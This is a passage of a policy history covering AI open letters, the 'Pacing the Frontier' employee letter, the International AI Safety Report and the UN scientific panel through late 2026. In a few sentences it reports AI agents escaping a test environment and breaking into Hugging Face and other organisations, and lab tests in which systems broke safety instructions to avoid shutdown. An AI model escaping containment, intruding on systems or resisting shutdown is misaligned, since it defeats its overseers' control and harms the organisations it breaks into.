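The earliest official reaction was hostile. MeriTalk reported that on 30 March General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, warned a congressional subcommittee that a pause could do harm. Three weeks later, Senator Mike Rounds raised and rejected the letter at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He thought the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us".

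All three witnesses agreed with him. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation and a former member of the National Security Commission on AI, said that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible". He also doubted that democracies would know how to use the time. He conceded one argument for a pause, that American laboratories needed to improve their security before foreign adversaries stole their models.

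Matheny's proposals were more successful than the pause letter's. He suggested using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs. Six months later President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to require reports on both. The pause letter had also called for governments to track large computing facilities, but Matheny had specified the legal power to use and what companies should report. Politico later reported that RAND had helped to draft the order, and there is no comparable evidence that the pause letter influenced it.

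The most favourable response came from members of the European Parliament, who published their own letter on 17 April, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), 12 members wrote that they shared some of the signatories' concerns but disagreed with the "more alarmist statements". They promised rules for *foundation models*, which are large models that other companies can adapt for many purposes. They also asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a global summit.

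These 12 members of Parliament had the power to keep at least half of that promise. They included Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, and several negotiators for other political groups. Parliament adopted rules for foundation models in June. The members had cited the letter even while distancing themselves from it, so they probably didn't cite it just to be polite.

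The order of events weakens the case, though. Euractiv had reported in mid-March, before the letter appeared, that Tudorache and Benifei were circulating draft obligations for general-purpose AI. In their reply, the members said they were rethinking their work because powerful AI had come into public use. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, also told Hurst in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* that the institute had been lobbying for such rules since the Commission first proposed the Act. The letter probably made the subject more urgent, but the rules were already being drafted, and the institute's earlier lobbying may have done more to shape them.

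The letter came up in the US Senate again on 16 May, when a subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI. The hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes a memorandum from the institute. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the signatories had been right. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed, said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He was more concerned about companies releasing systems to 100 million people without outside review. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He preferred audits and safety standards to a fixed-length pause, saying nobody had explained what would happen when it ended.

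In his opening remarks, Hawley said the senators couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology had not yet reached the public's attention. He took a question from the letter, but the hearing happened because of ChatGPT.

The last event that people often credit to the letter is the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, organised it to discuss the most capable AI systems, which some scientists feared could threaten humanity's existence (Kinnard, 2023). Governments agreed to cooperate on safety and commissioned a scientific report, but they did not discuss a six-month pause as a serious option. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, described the British process as the best hope for "slowing down" AI, a considerable retreat from his original demand.

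The members of the European Parliament had addressed their request for a summit to Brussels and Washington, not London. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) listed the summit, Biden's order and the AI Act among the developments of the year after the letter, but did not show that it had caused any of them. He acknowledged that AI companies had, if anything, sped up.

### One sentence about extinction

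On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble was more than twice as long as the statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such concerns and to show how many did.

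More than 350 people initially signed the one-sentence statement, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It committed them to no policy, so people who disagreed about much else could sign it.

The statement's influence on the British summit is hard to judge. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement, but he had already met three of its signatories, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, on 24 May. The risks they discussed included existential threats, according to the UK Government's account of the meeting. Nobody can separate the effect of their signatures from the effect of the meeting.

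There is better evidence that the statement changed how leaders talked. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in full in her annual address to Parliament that September, when she also proposed a global panel to assess AI. Sunak quoted it in a speech a week before the summit. Neither quoted the pause letter, probably because agreeing with it would have obliged them to do something difficult. The statement helped put extinction on the agenda, but it contained no text that lawmakers could borrow.

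### The objection about present harms

The most common objection to both texts was that they distracted from harm AI was already doing. Timnit Gebru, who had tested facial analysis software for *Gender Shades*, made this argument within days of the pause letter, in a joint statement with the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The letter had cited one of their papers in its first footnote. They wrote that the letter was about imaginary future minds, while the real problems were exploited workers, data taken without consent, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also thought warnings about all-powerful AI served as advertising for the companies selling it.

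One reply is that the two sets of concerns overlap. The pause letter opened with concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and several of its requests, such as liability and watermarks, would help people affected by existing systems. The interviews with signatories also suggest this overlap. But readers could easily have missed it because the letter's main demand concerned only models that did not yet exist.

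The objection that officials were distracted from current harms is weaker for the Senate and the European Parliament than for the Bletchley summit. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman remarked that the senators had spent most of the time on current risks, and Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". The European Parliament approved its rules for foundation models in the same vote as its bans on emotion recognition and predictive policing, so the rules did not crowd out the bans. A two-day summit has less room for additional topics than a bill does. Axios reported that the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told a conference in Washington that the Bletchley event was "aimed specifically at frontier AI", and the scientific report that governments commissioned there left out facial recognition.

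Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it may not apply to ministers, who have limited time to deal with each risk.

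Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the pause letter's organisers had implied that only they cared about humanity, and had therefore lost credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they needed.

### A call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further than a pause, calling for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatories, more than four times as many as signed the pause letter.

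No government appears to have adopted the prohibition. The US administration was moving in the opposite direction, and seven weeks later Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. The coalition's breadth may have influenced public debate, but the demand gave legislatures no test for either of its two conditions. It did not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how strong public support would have to be.

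### "Pacing the Frontier"

By the summer of 2026, AI companies themselves were asking for a way to slow down. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traced the change through several disclosures. On 4 June, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and called for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

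A week later, on 28 July, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of designing their successors. AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Society might need "the option to buy time", but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows down alone falls behind.

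The signatories asked only that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not specify the tools or ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the laboratories wanted neutral rules that would apply to every company at once, and a way to verify that a slowdown was happening. Some experts had in mind an arrangement like nuclear arms control. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

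The employees were asking the government to help work out how to verify an international pause. This request avoided the main objection to the 2023 letter, which was that nobody could verify such a pause, as Matheny had told the Senate.

| Letter | Main demand | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 |
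| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | More than 350 at release |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | 134,015 |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Support work on tools for slowing AI development | 1,324 by 2 August 2026 |

The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The total passed 1,200 the next day and had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. These totals are much smaller than the institute's, but the signatories included Amodei and four of Anthropic's other co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety.

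OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter the same day. On 29 July Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

### Employees, employers and independence

No government requested the letter, so it counts as independent under the definition used here. That definition is of limited help because the interested party was the industry. OpenAI helped word the letter, and the heads of some of the companies concerned signed it. The companies also held most of the evidence on how close they were to automating AI research, and the signatories published none of it with the letter.

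The central idea had also appeared in a company document. Nolan reports that Anthropic argued in June that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace AI's acceleration, and the employees used almost the same words in July. If Nolan's paraphrase is close to the original, the match is distinctive enough to suggest that an employer influenced its employees' letter, although Anthropic's staff may equally have written the company's version.

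Employees' signatures are more informative when signing carries a risk. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to retaliate against staff who raised safety concerns. Six signed anonymously. Two years later, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could sign a letter their employers supported with their names and job titles, and a few may have felt that their colleagues expected them to sign. The signatures from Google and Meta staff are probably better evidence of personal conviction, because neither company was reported to have endorsed the letter when it came out.

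The companies' endorsement can be read in two ways. One is that it was credible because companies that profit from moving fast were admitting, against their commercial interest, that they might need to stop. Altman had rejected a pause in 2023. The other is that the request served the companies' interests. It required nothing of them at the time and shifted part of the responsibility for slowing down to the government, a week after OpenAI's embarrassing disclosure. Limits that applied to everyone could also protect the companies already in front. A promise to act on their own would have helped outsiders choose between these readings.

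Some signatories went further in personal comments. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing pacing mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The common text was milder than either comment, much as the EU expert group's guidelines were milder than Metzinger had wanted. Without earlier drafts, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI's suggestions weakened the text or whether the organisers had always wanted one that more than a thousand people could sign.

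Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, was less suspicious. He told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was itself a warning.

### The letter on open-weight models

That same week, officials received another industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July, which defended models whose weights anyone can download. Willison reports that Microsoft led the letter and that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that open weights let many more researchers look for faults. They also defended *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs.

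Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later it published its own position, in which Amodei warned about authoritarian governments and the misuse of models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

OpenAI, by contrast, signed the open-weights letter and endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". The positions are compatible in principle, since the letter concerns how models are released and "Pacing the Frontier" concerns how fast companies develop them, but they are harder to reconcile in practice. Once a developer has released a model's weights, no government can recall them, and competitors can build on them during any slowdown. Axios reported that American laboratories and policymakers already feared losing ground to China, whose open-weight models were catching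 up. An official who preferred to do nothing about pacing could therefore cite the open-weights letter, which many of the largest technology companies had signed.

### The official response to December 2026

The clearest support in Congress came in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), which was a statement, not a bill. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House from New Jersey, endorsed the letter on 4 August and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the employees had not asked for. He began with the recent incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had hacked real organisations. The letter may have prompted his statement, but the incidents seem to have worried him more.

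The executive branch was occupied with other measures. Tech Policy Press (2026) described the federal response that July as piecemeal. The law firm Mintz (2026) listed the main measures up to early August, including Gold Eagle, a White House initiative to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle launched on 14 July, two weeks before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it. Mintz also reported that Illinois had become the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The pause letter's signatories had wanted outside audits in 2023, but so had many others, and the resemblance is too general to show influence.

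At the end of September, Trump signed a memorandum on an AI accord, which attracted attention partly because "United States" was misspelled under his signature (Parks, 2026, *Trump administration misspells United States in AI memorandum*). The employees had asked for international cooperation two months earlier, but the timing alone does not show that their request influenced the memorandum. World leaders at the UN had called for pacing and coordination a few days before the signing. The Future of Life Institute welcomed those calls but wanted practical solutions.

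Company leaders' proposals meanwhile became more specific. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require frontier laboratories to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. It would also let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

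*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Marcus had warned of the same danger at the 2023 Senate hearing, saying that rules could become so burdensome that only large companies could comply. Sacks's charge is more persuasive against the resident evaluators and compulsory assessments, which Anthropic could afford more easily than a new competitor could. But the waiting period would mostly restrain the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would give others time to catch up. Congress could reduce the advantage to large companies by exempting smaller developers.

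By early December no federal agency appeared to have taken up the employees' request. They had addressed it to "the U.S. government" without naming an office, and nobody in the government had a duty to respond. The economic stakes also discouraged officials from acting. Axios estimated in the summer that about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both endorsed the July letter, began work on the tools themselves but disagreed about how to measure the progress they wanted to slow. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well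 a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure would be easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable.

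## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Governments deciding whether to slow AI development need to know what the technology can do, and much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell it. To get a shared account of the evidence, governments have commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* and set up a UN scientific panel. The report grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, neither of which makes policy recommendations.

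The table sets out who controls what in each case.

| Control point | International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Capabilities and "emerging risks" of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | Britain chose the chair, who chose the writers | The Secretary-General proposed 40 members and the General Assembly appointed them |
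| Money | Britain, with some staff from Bengio's institute, Mila | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, with staff from UN agencies |
| Access to information | Published research, plus companies' comments on the draft | Published research |
| Review before release | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN comment but have no veto | No government or UN approval |
| Publication | Crown copyright, with release before a summit | The panel is responsible, with release before a yearly UN meeting |

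### Britain's office and Bengio's text

Britain runs the Safety Report's secretariat, but the writers control the report's content. Bengio and colleagues list 14 secretariat staff for the 2026 edition, nine from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The secretariat provides "operational support", according to the official announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

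More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists read early drafts. Government nominees, senior academic advisers, companies and civil-society organisations then read a consolidated version, and the writers incorporated their comments "where appropriate". A government that disagrees with the result can do little except withhold its name from the report.

The interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. Two short updates came out between the full editions because models were improving too quickly for a yearly report to stay current.

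The report's scope narrowed in its second edition. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as misuse and loss of control. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues covered only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argued that careful analysis is most useful there because uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, could cover the rest. This time they chose the scope themselves, after consulting widely. The governments at Bletchley had not required the narrower focus, since their declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy. Pouget and colleagues had criticised the project in 2024 for leaving out AI systems already in wide use, and the second edition narrowed the scope further.

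### The missing American nominee

The 2026 edition does not list the United States among the countries that nominated advisers, although the 2025 edition named its Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department gave no public reason.

The officials may have objected to something in the text, or the administration may have been withdrawing from international agreements in general, as it had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The second explanation fits better with what American officials said and did before and after. At the Paris summit a year earlier, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. The United States also voted against the membership of the UN panel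 in the month the 2026 edition appeared. But the officials had commented on drafts of the report, which suggests that they had not lost all interest in it.

The United States was the only government to withdraw its support for the report. The report lost little expertise as a result. Its writers and advisers include researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, and most of the leading American AI companies reviewed the draft. The political loss was larger, because those companies answer mainly to the US government.

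### What governments did with the Safety Report

British officials have praised the report, as might be expected from its sponsor. The science department, DSIT, called the interim version a "landmark moment of international collaboration", and in the 2026 edition the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described it as "an essential tool for policymakers".

There is less evidence that the report has been used. In Seoul, days after the interim version came out, ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which an AI model would pose a severe risk. The timing and audience are consistent with the report having influenced them, but the idea could also have come from the thresholds AI companies had published the year before. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference that Singapore's government supported, explicitly builds on the Safety Report.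 The report therefore clearly influenced a research agenda, though Bengio helped write both documents.

It is also hard to tell whether the Safety Report influenced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission appointed Bengio, the report's chair, to chair one of the groups that drafted the code. The code requires companies to assess risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, all of which the report also covers. But similar lists appear in the Bletchley declaration and the AI Act's recitals, and Bengio could have shaped the code even if the report had not existed.

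The Safety Report's most traceable contribution is the term "evidence dilemma." Bengio and colleagues use it to describe the problem that policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN panel adopted the term in its preliminary report and cited the Safety Report for it. The panel also cited the Safety Report on the weakness of existing rules and on the difficulty of controlling models once their weights are public.

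The summits moved away from the report's subject, as their names suggest. Bletchley hosted an AI Safety Summit, Paris an AI Action Summit and Delhi an AI Impact Summit. The first full edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris meeting, where President Emmanuel Macron was keener to promote French AI companies. An opinion article in The Straits Times described a "marked de-prioritization" of safety and blamed it mainly on American pressure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who advised on the 2026 edition, thought the summit had turned to "commercial opportunities". Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement. Britain, which had paid for the report, complained that the statement did not adequately address national security.

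In Delhi, the hosts concentrated on collecting signatures. According to Common Dreams, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who had written a foreword to the 2026 edition, told reporters that his government was trying to "maximize the number" of countries endorsing the declaration and hoped for more than 80. The easiest way to get that many endorsements is to have the declaration ask little of countries. Lawfare found a similar change in the G7 group of rich democracies, whose leaders had taken up safety concerns and then scaled them back to talk about prosperity instead.

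The Safety Report therefore seems to have influenced how experts and officials describe the risks more than what governments agreed to do about them. It could not have prevented the change in attitude in Paris, which followed an American election and a race for investment. But because the report contained no proposals, ministers could turn to other topics without having to reject anything in it.

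### A panel with distance from governments

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year from the panel. The panel may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary, and it issued one in September 2026. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.

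A June 2025 draft already contained the ban on recommendations, in almost the same wording as United Nations (2025). According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, negotiators added an explicit exclusion of military AI later that month. As a result, the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons, and it treats chemical and biological misuse involving armed forces as outside its mandate.

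The main dispute was over how much influence governments should have on the panel. In an account for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for the developing countries, said his side wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, so they could offer guidance on its administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. He said rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group, had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could review the annual report, but the Assembly did not create one. The United Nations' *FAQ* says the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". At the IPCC, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary line by line.

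The developing countries had a reasonable case. Rich countries can already influence AI research through the universities and companies they host, while the UN is one of the few places where a small state has an equal vote. However, any formal channel would have been open to every government, including those with the most to hide.

A plenary of member governments sets the IPCC's procedures, including its rules on conflicts of interest. The AI panel has more freedom, partly because governments could not agree on equivalent rules. Oweke explains that they passed a vague resolution instead, which left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write the rules. This is a heavy burden for the panel's 40 members, who mostly meet online and, in Oweke's view, know little about how the UN works.

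Governments also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance, because those agencies compete for mandates and donations. According to Oweke, member states did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on a group of agencies. Staff from several agencies take part, but the Office coordinates them. The editors answer to the panel on content and to the UN University on administration.

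On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The United States had asked for the recorded vote, and its representative called the panel a "significant overreach". She urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technology, although the resolution gave the panel no power to do either. She also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had picked the members, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. Secretary-General António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 applications. The people he chose include two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer.

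Britain voted in favour but asked the members to agree how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the answer.

### Members, employers and donors

Governments agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but its membership does not fully reflect this. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta and Silvio Savarese is the chief scientist of Salesforce. They make up a tenth of the panel, a much smaller share than companies had in the EU's expert group.

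Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, is a managing director at Sberbank, a large bank that also develops AI. Ukraine abstained, citing his links to Russian institutions and a potential conflict of interest.

The preliminary report shows why such links need explaining. The panel calls Meta's Llama models "powerful" in a passage on open-source AI that also mentions Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat. It also lists AI Journey, a conference that Sberbank organises, among the forums where developers and governments already meet. This doesn't prove favouritism, since the passage also covers Chinese, French, Emirati and Indian models, and any survey of the field would mention Llama. But readers can't tell who drafted the passage, or whether members stood aside when the panel discussed their employers' products.

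Money was a problem for the panel from the start. The resolution told the UN to support it "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which were to be public. When a journalist pointed out at a press conference that the UN had been warning it would run out of money in July, Guterres replied that he was sure there would be many ways to find funding (United Nations). In the preliminary report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund started by the founder of eBay, but does not give amounts. The three donor countries are all rich, and all had an interest in the argument about government influence.

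### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. It published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers seven areas, from AI capabilities to child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. The panel writes that no reliable methods exist for keeping highly autonomous systems under control, and that in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It also cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

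Much of the report deals with who benefits from AI. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel also shows how AI can fail people outside the main markets. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which has between 7 and 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

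The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes. It found them fragmented and concentrated at the company level, and noted that few people had measured whether they worked. It also listed seven subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and economy-wide productivity, and how much AI increases the danger of deliberately created pandemics.

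### An hour in Geneva

The panel's formal audience was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting created by the same resolution. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the panel's report came out. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* includes the programme, which set aside one hour for the presentation of the panel's report.

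The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs instead of a negotiated agreement. According to CADE, its recurring themes were the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, the need for skills and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. The panel had written about all of these, but the General Assembly had put most of them on the agenda in resolution 79/325, ten months before the panel's report existed. The overlap is therefore poor evidence that the report influenced the meeting. Child protection is a partial exception because the resolution did not list it and the panel emphasized it, but many governments were already worried about children's use of chatbots.

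No government had to respond to the findings. Under the resolution, though, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy that year. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the panel's next annual report will inform the Dialogue. If governments adopt any of its findings in those consultations, the text will be much easier to trace to the panel than anything from Geneva.

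The Dialogue also had competition, because governments could take the subject to whichever meeting suited them. Brookings counted it among several AI summits within about six weeks, including a large conference in Shanghai and a G7 meeting where the heads of AI companies joined the leaders' table.

### Two critiques of the panel

The most detailed criticism came two days after the Dialogue opened, from five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected less to the findings than to the lack of information about how the panel had reached them. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the EU's expert group and of the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

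Tucker and colleagues first objected that the panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of interests for individual members. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and afterwards, but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues note that, among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database, while the IPCC keeps its forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. They wanted the panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a committee that could make members stand aside.

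The second complaint was that the report smoothed over disagreement. The panel's mandate is to record where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is "expected to endorse every single point". The list of seven uncertain subjects partly meets this objection by showing what the panel does not know, but it does not show where members disagree or why. Ireland's representative had been able to record a dissent in the Safety Report, and a 40-member panel drawn from every region presumably had at least as much to disagree about.

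Tucker and colleagues also pointed out that the panel warns against relying on developers to assess their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This fairly describes much of the evidence on capabilities, because the panel's mandate limits it to synthesising existing research. It has no power to test models or demand companies' data. One of the critics' examples, the estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, is weaker because it comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models but does not develop them. METR does depend on companies for early access to some models, so the panel could have explained how much weight it gave to such sources.

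The critics' last main objection was that the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's best-known members research, and covered the harm existing systems do less thoroughly. Dignum had taken a similar view in the EU group. The report only partly supports this objection, because it has whole chapters on human rights, culture and children. But the panel did not explain how it ranked its subjects, so nobody can check whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

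In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticized the panel's definition of AI, comparing it with earlier official definitions and finding that mentions of people had gradually disappeared.

| Definition | How it refers to the people behind a system |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Systems pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
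| OECD, 2023 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit", with no mention of design |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Designed to operate" returns, but "human-defined" does not |
| UN panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives or design |

Salvaggio argues that a definition like this makes AI look as if it came from nowhere, and that policies based on it will overlook the people responsible. He acknowledges that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". He attributes the definition to Bengio's concern with AI systems that act in ways their designers did not expect, and thinks this concern also suits companies that want their products to seem powerful.

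The practical danger is probably smaller than Salvaggio suggests, because a law can define AI without mentioning developers and still give them duties elsewhere, as the EU's AI Act does with "providers". But a definition is one of the few things lawmakers can copy from a report that makes no recommendations, so the panel had good reason to word it carefully.

The panel does not appear to have replied publicly to either article. The UN's *FAQ*, which predates both, answers one point raised by Tucker and colleagues, who were unsure whether governments could filter the panel's findings. It rules out any review or approval by the UN. It also mentions the duty to disclose interests but gives no access to the disclosures. Pressure increased in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties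 to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. An acknowledgement of conflicts by the UN carries some weight because it was against the UN's interest, but it does not show that the donors affected the findings.

### What a ban on recommendations protects and costs

A report without recommendations can win support from governments that want opposite policies. China, the EU, Saudi Arabia and Britain all nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report. A government that favours open-weight models and one that wants to restrict them can both accept the UN panel's statement that developers cannot withdraw such a model after its release, but they would not both accept a proposal to license these releases. China Daily quotes Stephen Clare, one of the Safety Report's two lead writers, as saying that policymakers need to understand the situation better "regardless of where you stand on various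 policy questions".

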